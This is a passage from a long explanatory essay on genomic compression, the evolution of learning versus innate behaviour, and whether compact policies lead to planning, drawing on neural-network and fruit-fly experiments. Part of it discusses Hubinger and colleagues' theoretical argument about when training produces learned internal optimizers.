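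The researchers next tested whether a genome optimized for handwritten digits would help with other tasks. They used it to start a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Despite its edge-like features, the network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to forget the digits. The researchers suspect that both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge of images.

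Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked much better. A network starting from random weights needed about 20 passes through the training data, while one starting from the uncompressed CIFAR-10 weights needed only one pass. A network built by the CIFAR-10 genome did as well as the one with uncompressed weights, with 92 times fewer transferred parameters. So most of the improvement came from having already learned about photographs.

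Compression itself helped in the early layers, which detect simple features. When the researchers transferred only the first layer and left the others random, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes, while the uncompressed version took 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, because those layers had specialised in the CIFAR-10 categories, which did not help with reading numbers.

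A genome hundreds of times smaller than the network it builds can store a skill that works at birth without making the network any better at learning, so compression alone does not necessarily favour learners. The outer loop rewarded innate skill and not fast learning, because E₀ measures the error before training. The paper justifies this objective with a simple survival model in which animals that are competent at birth replace those that must learn everything.

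The experiment also could not have produced a network that inherits its way of learning, because the researchers trained every network by gradient descent. The genome encoded the weights but no instructions for changing them, so at most it could provide a starting point from which gradient descent would do well. The results don't rule out a genome that encodes a learning procedure, and Shuvaev and colleagues suggest optimizing the learning rules along with the wiring as a future extension.

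### Limits of the model

The outer loop imitates evolution poorly. In each round, the phenotype network trains on the task, and its trained weights then reshape the genome. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, and animals do not inherit brain wiring this way. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. They compare it to the Baldwin effect, in which selection favours animals that learn a behaviour quickly and the behaviour gradually becomes innate.

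Gradient descent also computes which way to adjust every number in the genomic network. Natural selection provides much less guidance, because it depends only on which animals reproduced. The experiments still show that short genomes can encode skilled networks, since that does not depend on how the genomes were found. But they give little indication of whether mutation and selection would find those genomes, or how long it would take.

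The largest of these networks, for BeamRider, has 3.3 million weights, and a mouse brain has at least 20,000 times as many synapses. The compression ratios count parameters rather than bits, so they overstate the saving in information if the genomic network's parameters need higher precision than the weights they generate.

### Adding chance

The genomic network always builds the same phenotype network. Biological development is less exact, so even genetically identical animals end up with different brains. Hiesinger and Hassan (2018) conclude in a review that this variability contributes to robustness against disturbances. In fruit flies, random differences in the wiring of one group of neurons account for some of the differences in how individuals orient towards objects.

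Lachi and colleagues built this variation into the model. Their genome groups neurons into types and stores the mean and spread of the connection strengths for each pair of types. Each new network draws its weights at random from those distributions. A genome with only one type produces an ordinary randomly initialised network. If every neuron has its own type, the genome describes each connection separately and saves no space. The design builds on an earlier "probabilistic skeleton" by Stöckl and colleagues, who used simulated spiking neurons and an evolutionary search. Lachi and colleagues changed it so that gradient descent could replace the evolutionary search.

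On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the deterministic genome did better at mild compression and the random one did better at high compression. This fits the idea that a very small genome does best to specify general tendencies and leave the details open. But when the random genome controlled a simulated four-legged "ant" with 128 cell types, which is no compression, it earned only about 75% of the reward of a standard network. On HalfCheetah it earned about 45%. In both tasks performance fell sharply at around 16 types.

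The researchers drew 100 networks from a single genome and tested each on the normal ant and on one with longer legs. Networks that did well with one body tended to do well with the other (a correlation of 0.64). For a simulated robot, the correlation between performance on stairs and on rough ground was only 0.065, so some networks were good on stairs and others on rough ground. This variation makes a population more likely to include some individuals that cope in an unpredictable environment.

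The average performance of the sampled ant networks was also better than that of a single network whose weights were all set to the means. Lachi and colleagues explain this with an approximation:

average error of sampled networks − error of the mean network ≈ ½ Σ cᵢ rᵢ².

Here cᵢ is the curvature of the error in direction i, and rᵢ² is the sampled networks' average squared distance from the mean network in that direction. At the bottom of a valley, the error curves upward in every direction, so moving away from the bottom increases it. The sampled networks can do better on average than the mean network only if the error curves downward in some directions. The researchers argue that training tends to settle at such points and then widen the variation in those directions. A simpler reason may also be that training scored only the sampled networks, so nothing pushed the mean network to perform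 well.

### Repeating a module

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, combined a genomic network with the older rule of copying a circuit. Their network reads a stream of binary digits and has to remember the most recent digits. In the harder of their two tasks, it reports whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to a limit N. They first trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons on the shortest length. Once it passed 98% accuracy, they copied the module, froze the copy's internal wiring and assigned it the next length. Repeating this produced a chain of identical modules.

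The modules were identical, but the connections between them had to differ, because an earlier study had found that copying those connections did not work. If the connections are trained directly, the number of weights grows with N × M², where M is the number of neurons in a module, and exceeds 240,000 for modules of 80 neurons and sequences up to 40. Hamidi and colleagues instead had a small genomic network generate each weight from the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module's position in the chain. The genomic network's size barely changed as the task got longer, and the resulting networks solved tasks of the same difficulty.

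The generated connections were also simpler, with a correlation of 0.67 to 0.90 from one module to the next, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained connections. The genomic network had learned to reuse a pattern with small changes, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. At smaller module sizes, the networks it generated were also more robust to random changes in their weights. That comparison is less certain, because the researchers applied changes of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, whose weights differed in scale.

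Learning fits naturally into this design, since the recurrent wiring inside the modules stays fixed and only simple output connections need to adapt. But Hamidi and colleagues measured parameter counts, robustness and compressibility, and did not test whether a network with inherited wiring learns an unfamiliar task faster.

### Selecting for learning

Barabási and colleagues ran such a test, using the gene-expression rule W = X O Xᵀ. Gradient descent adjusts X and O directly, and the rule generates new weights for every batch of training examples, so no trained weights pass back into the genome. The updates still rely on gradients, which natural selection lacks.

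The basic version compressed poorly. A single-layer digit classifier with 7,840 weights reached its full 93% accuracy only when the genome had 90% as many parameters as the classifier, because X still held a separate row of numbers for every input neuron. The researchers then placed the neurons on a grid and made each gene's expression fade with distance from a centre, as a chemical gradient does in an embryo. Each gene now needed only three numbers per layer, two for the centre and one for the width, however many neurons the layer had. With this change, a larger two-layer network scored above 80% at 4,000-fold compression, or about 150 numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues' algorithm had scored 79% at 1,038-fold compression on a similar network.

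Barabási and colleagues also compared their rule with a generic method that multiplies a fixed random matrix by a small learned one. The generic method did about as well on the two-layer network. Networks for digit recognition therefore seem easy to compress in several ways, and the high compression ratios are not evidence that gene-like rules are especially suited to building brains.

The test of learning used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network saw one example of each of five unfamiliar characters, adjusted its weights in two steps of gradient descent, and then classified new drawings of the same characters. Guessing would score 20%. The outer loop changed the wiring rules to improve the score *after* those two steps, so in this experiment selection acted on the ability to learn.

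An uncompressed network trained with the same outer loop reached 89.5% accuracy. The gene-based rule reached 90.5% at 10-fold compression and 89.3% at 25-fold, and the grid version reached 86.1% at 500-fold and 83.2% at 1,000-fold. Fast learning appeared with or without a bottleneck, so the outer loop most likely selected for it. The one clear benefit of compression appeared with further outer-loop training, when the uncompressed network began to overfit and lost accuracy on new characters while the compressed networks held steady.

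Researchers still chose the learning method for the Omniglot genomes, although the outer loop tuned how quickly different groups of weights changed. In other work, the learning rule evolves too, as in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021). *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) combines networks grown from a compact genome with a learning rule whose two parameters are the same for every synapse. Evolution could find suitable values for each task, but performance depended mainly on the wiring grown from the genome.

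## From a short genome to learning and planning

In the Omniglot experiment, the outer loop produced fast learners because it scored networks after they had learned, and it did so with or without compression. A different argument derives learners and planners from compression itself. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's article on Zador's work gives a loose version, in which people may learn quickly because the limits of the genome force them to adapt. Hubinger and colleagues give a tighter one, which rests on four premises:

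1. Some tasks need a complex policy, in the sense that a full list of the right action for every situation would be very long.
2. The base optimizer, whether evolution or a training process, favours policies with short descriptions.
3. A policy that exploits the structure of the task has a shorter description than a list of answers.
4. A system that searches for good actions is a policy of this kind, because its description has to contain the search procedure but not the results.

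If all four hold, the base optimizer will tend to produce mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about machine learning, but they suggest that in evolution, the information funnel between DNA and the brain "might" also favour mesa-optimizers.

The first premise is true of some tasks and false of others. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a base optimizer need not produce a model that searches. Even a hard task may not need a complex solution. Hamidi and colleagues take their compressed networks as a sign that a network's complexity is partly independent of the difficulty of its task. A classifier trained on random noise gains nothing from compression, because no structure connects the inputs to the labels. The argument applies to tasks between these extremes, whose instances differ greatly in detail but share a structure. Hubinger and colleagues give the examples of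 chess, Go and shogi, where looking ahead with a rough sense of which positions are promising is a strategy that works from every position.

### Two ways to save bits

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with the task of finding a path through a maze from start to finish. Suppose the path passes 1,000 junctions, each with two ways to go, and the correct turns follow no pattern. A policy that stores every turn needs 1,000 bits for one such maze and 50,000 for fifty. A procedure that searches for a path through any maze has a fixed length. If that length is, for illustration, 5,000 bits, the search procedure is five times as long as one stored path and a tenth as long as fifty.

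Training on a single maze could produce a system that can solve all mazes. If the maze's path had more than 5,000 junctions, the search procedure would be the shorter policy, and a base optimizer that selected for short programs might find it.

The search procedure is so short because the agent receives the maze as input. Giving the agent an inborn map instead would save no bits, because the map and the search procedure together describe the path, and together they can't be shorter than its shortest description. To save bits, the agent has to get the layout by looking at the maze or exploring it.

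Learning and planning save bits in the genome for different reasons. With learning, experience supplies the bits instead. An animal that explores fifty mazes and remembers the paths stores 50,000 bits in its brain that did not come from its genome, so its final policy can be far more complex than its genome.

A planner can store less information because it can compute its choices when it needs them. Without outside information, it cannot produce anything more complex than itself, since its program already describes everything it will output. In chess, a short set of rules determines the best move in every position. The full table of best moves is far too large to write down, but the rules and a program that plays out every possible continuation are a short description of it. A planner stores that description and works out a move when it needs one.

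| Policy | Inherited bits, one maze | Inherited bits, fifty mazes | Where the path comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every turn | 1,000 | 50,000 | The genome |
| Explore and remember | 5,000 | 5,000 | Experience, then memory |
| Search a visible maze | 5,000 | 5,000 | Computation on every visit |

In the table, the learner and the planner have the same illustrative length. An animal that both learns and plans saves the most, because it can use one learned map for many journeys. With 1,000 places on the map, it can plan nearly a million trips without storing any of them.

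Experiments with evolved computer programs give some evidence that selection leaves out what learning will supply. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) used genetic programming, which improves a population of small programs through random variation and selection. The researchers attached a learner to each program and refitted it in every generation, but offspring did not inherit what it had learned. On tasks that required determining whether the inputs contained an odd or even number of ones, innate accuracy did not catch up with accuracy after learning, and the contribution of learning grew over the generations. Ordinary genetic programming, which has no learner, did make the behaviour innate, and on one benchmark the innate score rose from 0.892 to 1.000. The experiments compared programs with and without a learner, so they do not isolate any effect of limited space.

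### How strongly evolution favours short descriptions

A limit on genome size is a weaker constraint than the preference for brevity in the second premise. It rules out policies that do not fit, but it does not favour the shortest of those that do. Yudkowsky estimates the brain's share of the genome at 60 million bits. Fifty stored paths would take up less than a thousandth of that, so the limit alone would not stop an animal from inheriting them.

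Mutation does give shorter genomes a small advantage, because each functional base is a place where a mutation can do harm. Suppose two genomes build equally good animals but one needs 1,000 fewer bits, or 500 bases. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ per base, the shorter genome avoids a harmful mutation in about five of every million copies. In a population of 10,000, chance overwhelms any advantage smaller than about one in 20,000, so selection would not favour the shorter genome unless it saved about 10,000 bits. Replacing fifty paths with a search procedure would save 45,000 bits, enough for selection to act on, though slowly.

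Evolution probably favours shorter instructions, but only when they are much shorter and the longer version does not perform noticeably better. A small improvement in behaviour would easily outweigh the disadvantage of a few thousand extra bits.

### When run-time search is worth the effort

Hubinger and colleagues have another argument for search, based on the effort of finding a good policy. They measure this effort in bits of optimization power, which Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second-best of eight outcomes is worth two bits, because a random choice would do at least as well a quarter of the time.

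Reaching a given level of performance takes a minimum number of these bits, but either the base optimizer or the system it produces can supply them. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers had to optimize it only once, while the program had to optimize its moves again in every game.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the choice with a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N distinct situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of effort to spend. It can spend some of them on producing a system that does x bits of optimization for itself at run time, at a cost of f(x). It spreads the remainder over the N situations as ready-made responses. The best amount of run-time optimization is

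x* = argmax [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ],

where argmax means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. The first term is divided by N because a response tuned for one situation is useless in the others. The second term is not divided, because the system can direct all of its run-time optimization at the situation it is in.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of run-time optimization requires ten bits of effort, so that f(x) = 10x. Using all of P for search gives 100 bits of run-time optimization, available in every situation.

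| Number of situations (N) | Bits per situation, ready-made responses only | Bits per situation, search only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

Search is worthwhile only when N is greater than 10. In general, another bit of run-time optimization is worth adding as long as it takes fewer than N bits to produce.

If every bit of search uses the same amount of the budget, the best choice is to put the whole budget into one strategy. If each further bit uses more than the last, a mixture can be better. Suppose x bits of search use f(x) = x²/10. Then 100 bits still use 1,000, as before, but the first few use very little. With ten situations, the best choice is 50 bits of search, which use 250. The remaining 750 give 75 bits per situation, for a total of 125 in each, while either pure strategy gives 100. Strong chess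 programs also combine a trained evaluation of positions with a search through possible moves.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how computation in training trades off against computation at run time. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how much they searched when choosing a move. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times more computation in training could replace about fifteen times more at run time. Jones had expected that the same improvement in play would take much less computation at run time than in training. He settled on the same explanation as in the toy model, that search at run time has to optimize for only one position, while training has to optimize for all of them.

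### What the model assumes

Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The most important is that every situation needs its own policy. If one rule worked in all N situations, the effort spent on it would count in full in each of them, and the ready-made response would be worth 1,000 bits regardless of N. N must therefore count only situations that share no useful rule, and an environment that looks very diverse can contain few of these.

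The model also assumes that the resources needed to build a search procedure do not depend on N, because optimization works in much the same way everywhere. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues concede that they will depend on N to some extent. A search with no knowledge of its subject is usually too slow to be useful. For example, computers can quickly check whether a set of logical conditions is consistent if the conditions have certain special forms, but nobody knows a fast method for every case. A searcher for a more varied environment would probably need more built-in knowledge, and therefore more resources to build.

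The formula also omits how often a situation recurs. An animal that meets the same situation ten thousand times has to search ten thousand times, unless it remembers the result, while a stored response takes almost no effort to reuse. Search therefore has the advantage over stored responses when an animal meets many rare situations rather than a few common ones.

Most importantly, the model covers optimization effort but has no term for storage, such as the size of a genome or the length of a program. The optimization needed to find a string can differ enormously from the length of its shortest description. Finding a string of 10,000 ones among all binary strings of that length takes 10,000 bits of optimization, although the string has a very short description. If any string of that length is acceptable, finding one takes no optimization, even though a typical string has no short description.

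An animal with an unlimited genome would therefore have the same reason to search in this model. If selection can add only a certain number of bits per generation, evolution's budget, P, is limited however much DNA there is. In the toy model, the variety of the environment and the slowness of selection can explain why evolution might produce planners, without any role for the genomic bottleneck.

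### Short rules that do the same job

The compression argument does depend on storage, and its weakest step is the move from a short policy to one that searches, because some short policies do not search. If the maze has no loops, for example, filling in dead ends until only the path is left solves it. This rule never compares two paths and has no objective, so a system that follows it is not an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

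Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, studied a network that seems to have learned something close to this rule. The network applies the same block of weights to a maze repeatedly, and earlier researchers had trained it on mazes nine squares wide. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved every test maze up to 99 squares wide. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output agreed with dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. Like dead-end filling, it failed by leaving loops in its answer.

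The match with dead-end filling was not perfect. When the start square had more than one exit, accuracy on the smallest mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them. Still, a system can solve every maze in its test, including mazes over a hundred times larger in area than any it trained on, without searching over paths.

Chess is a harder test, because no simple rule plays it well. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to choose good moves directly would plausibly have to learn something like a search through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on positions from 10 million human games. The networks learned to predict the values that the chess program Stockfish had estimated for every legal move in each position. Producing those estimates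 took about 8,864 days of computing time. To play, a network scored each legal move and chose the one it scored highest, without any programmed look-ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, with 270 million weights, reached an Elo rating (a measure of relative playing strength) of 2,299 in a tournament between chess programs. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses networks with 27.6 million weights. Without search, these networks scored 1,777 or 1,992, depending on which output chose the moves. When they simulated 400 continuations per move, they scored 2,470. Search can therefore stand in for stored knowledge, since it added at least 478 points without adding any weights. Increasing Ruoss and colleagues' network from 9 million to 270 million weights added 274 points.

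Ruoss and colleagues warn that differences in training make the comparison between the programs inexact. Their result also leaves Hubinger and colleagues' prediction open. The networks had no programmed search, but they may have learned some form of it internally, or they may equally have learned a very large collection of judgements about positions. Playing strength alone is not enough to tell which, because whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it.

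When a network has to be small, repeated computation helps a great deal. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a network of at most 7 million weights that revises its answer up to 16 times. It solved 85% of a set of hard mazes and 87% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, while an earlier network with 27 million weights solved 75% and 55%. Keeping the same number of weights but reducing the computation in each revision to less than a third lowered the Sudoku score to 74%. Doubling the weights instead of repeating a smaller network gave 80%.

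In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller networks, with between 9,000 and 128,000 weights. At every size, the networks solved about 99% of 1,000 unseen mazes with paths of 100 to 140 squares. The smallest took two to three times as many training steps as the largest to reach a perfect score on the mazes used to check progress. On Sudoku, accuracy fell from 98.5% with 12,000 weights to 54% with 6,000.

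The version of these small networks that Salvatori and colleagues tested at all these sizes does search. It keeps a record of the values still possible for each square, removes unlikely ones, guesses when stuck and starts again if it reaches a contradiction. But the researchers wrote that procedure themselves, and training only supplied the judgements that guide it. They also connected the network's units in the pattern of the maze, and the weight counts do not include that pattern. The experiments confirm that a short program with plenty of computing time can replace a long list of answers, but they do not show that a preference for small networks leads training to discover search.

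A preference for short descriptions selects whichever short program performs well enough, so it favours search only when no comparably short rule does as well. One example is a game in which two players take turns adding one of two letters to a string. After each turn, a hash function scrambles the string so thoroughly that nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the result. The first digit of the final string decides the winner. A rule of thumb is no help, and with ten turns a player would have to work through up to 1,024 continuations. Finding food, avoiding predators and building webs all have far more regularities that a rule could use.

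### What a learner or planner has to inherit

The 5,000 bits in the maze example stand for everything that makes learning or planning possible. A learner needs a rule for changing its connections and a signal that distinguishes good results from bad. The fruit-eater must inherit a way for sweetness to strengthen the behaviour that led to it, and a tendency to wander before it knows where fruit grows. It also needs assumptions about the world, such as that a grove will be in the same place tomorrow.

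There is a mathematical limit on how short such a learner can be. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A very simple program can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating pattern, however long and irregular the repeated part is, without having that pattern built in.

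But every predictor also gets some sequence completely wrong, namely the one made by running it and writing down the opposite of each prediction. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. So a program that can learn *every* sequence with a description of up to n bits must itself be about n bits long, even with unlimited data and computing time. Legg also shows that a program only slightly longer than n bits is enough.

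So a short learner cannot be good at everything. It works because its built-in assumptions suit the sequences it meets, and a genome has to use bits to encode those assumptions. Short learners are still useful because animals do not need to learn every possible pattern, but the theorem implies that the length of a learner depends on its environment.

Planning requires a list of possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to and a way to score the results. AlphaZero's programmers supplied the first two by giving it the rules of chess. An animal has to inherit or learn its equivalent of the rules, and a search that relies on poor predictions can do worse than a simple habit. If the animal learns to make these predictions, its genome has to encode a way to learn as well as a way to plan.

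### Time, energy and reachability

Description length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. The shortest perfect chess program, which tries every continuation to the end of the game, would never finish choosing its first move. A useful planner has to stop early and estimate which positions are good, which requires stored knowledge. An animal under attack has even less time, and computing an escape route is useless if the predator arrives first. A slightly longer program that stores a few fast reactions can therefore be better.

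Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers, because it rewards a base optimizer for preparing answers in advance. They speculatively conjecture that the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, or the one with the fewest layers, cannot be a mesa-optimizer. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates without loops, so every repetition of a step needs new gates, and a small circuit has to do little work in total. A short computer program, by contrast, can repeat a step a billion times without getting longer.

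Brains resemble both. A neural circuit can run repeatedly, like a program, but every neuron and every signal it sends uses energy. Learning also needs connections that can store what the animal learns, and while it learns, the animal performs worse than one born competent. In a world with fifty familiar mazes, these drawbacks could easily outweigh the burden of storing 50,000 bits.

Even if a policy that searches would perform best, evolution or gradient descent also has to be able to reach it. Both improve what they already have, mostly in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may need many of its parts in place before it improves performance at all, so such a process might never assemble them.

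In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find connections in graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. With the right training examples, the networks learned a real search algorithm that merges short paths into longer ones. As the graphs grew, the networks had more trouble learning the task. Making them larger didn't help, and letting them write out intermediate steps didn't remove the difficulty. A program for searching a graph is short and would easily fit in a larger network, so training can struggle to find an algorithm even when it is simple and the network has room for it.

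## When natural selection favours learning over innate behaviour

The compression argument attributes learning to limited space in the genome. Biologists have an older explanation that does not depend on genome size. Conditions differ from one life to the next, so an animal does better if it can learn the right behaviour for itself. This implies that selection should favour innate behaviour wherever conditions stay the same, because learning takes time and involves mistakes.

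### The price of a slow start

Zador compares two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. Species X reaches 98% of its mature performance at birth. Species Y starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. X will displace Y because more of its young survive the first month and it can breed sooner.

Shuvaev and colleagues express the survival part of this argument as a formula:

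p(t + 1) = p(t) [1 − β(1 − c(t))].

Here p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, and c(t) is the share of its responses that are correct. The constant β, between 0 and 1, is the probability of dying at each step for an animal that gets everything wrong. An animal that makes no mistakes never dies in this model.

Suppose each step is a day, β is 0.02, and a mature animal makes no mistakes. If species X stays at 98% accuracy for the month, its daily risk of death is 0.04%, and 98.8% of its young are alive after 30 days. If species Y improves steadily from 50% to 100%, its daily risk falls from 1% to zero, and 85.6% survive. X therefore has about 15% more survivors in each generation. If X started as 1% of a mixed population, it would make up 99% after about 64 generations. Shuvaev and colleagues got a similar result with their digit recognisers, treating accuracy as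 fitness. Model animals that inherited 94% accuracy replaced those that started at 10% within several dozen generations.

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. Every generation has to feed, fight, flee and mate, and an animal has a few days to a few years to get these right. Spiders hunt from birth and a colt walks within hours. Insects and other short-lived animals have the least time to recover from a slow start, and most of their behaviour is innate. Some of it could hardly be learned. Nineteenth-century naturalists pointed out that many insects never meet their parents or offspring, so an adult cannot learn from either where to lay its eggs.

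The comparison is lopsided because it assumes that X and Y end up equally good. Zador expects the result to change when the environment changes within about one lifetime, because learning can then make an animal perform better than innate behaviour could. The table adds a third animal, whose behaviour is entirely innate and suits the place where it was born only 80% of the time, perhaps because it doesn't know where the groves are.

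| Animal | Alive after 10 days | Alive after 30 days | Alive after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate, 98% correct | 99.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Learner, 50% rising to 100% in 30 days | 91.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Innate, 80% correct | 96.1% | 88.7% | 78.6% |

The learner overtakes the badly adapted innate animal after about 39 days. If the species breeds at 30 days, selection favours the innate animal, although it keeps making mistakes that a learner would have stopped making. If the species breeds at 60 days, selection favours the learner. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. A long life in a variable world is one possible reason, but parents who feed and protect their young also make early mistakes less dangerous, which in effect lowers β.

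### Change and reliability

A changing environment does not always favour learning. Suppose an animal must choose between red and yellow fruit, one of which is poisonous, and red is safe in a share *f* of generations. An innate preference for red is then correct with probability *f*. A learner tries both and then relies on its experience, which guides later choices correctly with probability *q*. If learning had no disadvantages, selection would favour it whenever *q* was greater than *f*.

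If red is always safe, *f* is 1 and no learner can do better. If the fruits swap between generations but never during a life, *f* is 0.5 and *q* can be close to 1, which is the best case for learning. If they swap every few hours, *f* is still 0.5, but what the animal learns in the morning doesn't help it choose in the afternoon, so *q* is also 0.5 and the learner does no better than an animal that always eats red. Selection therefore favours learning only when the environment varies between lives and is fairly steady within each one.

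The biologist David Stephens analysed this mixture of change and regularity in 1991 and later worked with Aimee Dunlap to test his analysis on evolving fruit flies. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) separated change into parts and found that both its amount and its predictability affected selection. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) extended the question to memory in her dissertation, *Change and reliability*. Using a mathematical model and an experiment with blue jays, she concluded that what is worth remembering depends jointly on the rate of change and on time.

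The most obvious disadvantage of learning is that the animal starts out inexperienced. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle an unfamiliar flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they are still poor at finding food. Inexperience matters less the longer the animal has left to use what it learns. Suppose *f* is 0.6, *q* is 0.9, and the learner guesses for its first 20 choices. Over a life of 100 choices, it is right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for an innate preference. Over a life of 25 choices, it is right only 58% of the time, so the innate preference does better.

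Learning also takes energy that an animal could have used for growth or eggs. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) distinguishes the energy an animal uses when it learns from the disadvantage of having the ability to learn, which an animal has even if it never learns anything. Biologists had very little direct evidence of either until Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability.

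### Breeding flies that learn

Mery and Kawecki gave each generation of flies two jellies to lay their eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The flies then had six hours with fresh jellies without quinine. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. They put the quinine in the pineapple in one generation and in the orange in the next, so an inherited preference for either fruit gave no lasting advantage. Eight populations of 150 flies lived under these conditions, and eight control populations never encountered quinine.

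From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter hours earlier. In later tests they learned faster than control flies. One 45-minute exposure to quinine changed their choices, whereas controls needed three or five, depending on the fruit. After seven exposures the two groups chose alike. The selected flies also remembered for longer, still responding three hours after training, while the controls' response was undetectable after two. They could apply the skill to apple and tomato, which had not been used in their breeding. Their innate preference between orange and pineapple did not change. Mery estimates that by generation 23, better learning gave a 15% reproductive advantage under this regime.

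Better learning had drawbacks. The researchers put ten eggs from a selected or control population into a small vial with ten eggs of a standard laboratory strain. With 125 milligrams of yeast, larvae from the selected and control populations survived equally well. With 50 or 25 milligrams, larvae from the selected populations competed less successfully. The disadvantage remained in crosses between different selected populations, which should have cancelled any effect of inbreeding. In a separate experiment, flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than similar flies with nothing to learn.

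These experiments are good evidence that environmental change alone can select for learning. The researchers changed the flies' surroundings without altering the size of their genome, and learning improved in a few months. But the control flies could also learn with enough training, so the experiments explain why an existing ability improved, not how animals first acquired it.

Other insects have responded to selection less consistently. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, researchers trained parasitic wasps to associate a host with a yellow or blue background and bred only from those that chose the right colour a day later. Learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* describes a similar attempt to breed fruit flies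 that were better at learning about smells. The flies' climbing changed, but their learning and memory did not improve. Both projects chose the parents by test score, so a failure to respond more likely reflects a lack of suitable genetic variation, or a noisy test, than the disadvantages of learning.

### Learning when nothing changes

A further experiment complicates the idea that selection favours learning only in a changing environment. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) used the same jellies but rewarded laying eggs on the same fruit in every generation, orange for some populations and pineapple for others. Half of the populations in each group also encountered quinine in the wrong fruit during the first three hours, so they could learn to avoid that fruit. The others had only their innate preference.

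After 46 generations, the populations that had met quinine were better at learning than those that had not, even though a strong innate preference would have served all of these flies well. Mery and Kawecki explain this with a model by the biologist Daniel Papaj, in which learning remains useful as long as the inherited preference falls short of the best one. Their flies' preferences fell far short, since even the populations with the strongest innate preference for pineapple laid only about half of their eggs on it. Learning can therefore make up for slow evolution as well as for changes in the environment. In principle, this advantage disappears once the best preference is innate, but Mery and Kawecki suspect that flies may be unable to evolve a perfect preference, in which case the advantage would last.

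The chance to learn also led populations to evolve a stronger innate preference for pineapple, but a weaker one for orange, than populations without that chance. At the start, the flies laid about 42% of their eggs on pineapple. After 46 generations of selection for pineapple without quinine, the surviving populations laid 41% to 43% there, barely changed from the start. The populations that had the chance to learn laid 45% to 52% there when tested without training. The pineapple comparison rests on only four populations of each kind, because an insecticide accident killed the others.

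According to Mery, learning changes how much genetic differences affect reproduction. If learning brings nearly every fly to the right fruit, flies leave similar numbers of offspring whether or not their genes favour that fruit, so the innate preference evolves slowly. If learning works best in flies that already prefer the right fruit, it increases their advantage over the others, and the innate preference evolves faster.

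### How learned behaviour becomes innate

The pineapple result resembles the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour gradually becomes innate. Animals whose innate behaviour is nearly right can survive by learning the rest, which gives selection time to favour genes that produce the full behaviour without learning.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the idea with a deliberately extreme simulation. An animal's brain has 20 possible connections, and only one way of setting them is useful. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One form sets the connection correctly, another sets it wrongly, and the third leaves it to learning. There are about a million possible settings, and a brain with 19 of the 20 connections right is as useless as one with none right. Hinton and Nowlan compare the solution to a needle in a haystack, because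 nothing indicates when evolution is getting closer.

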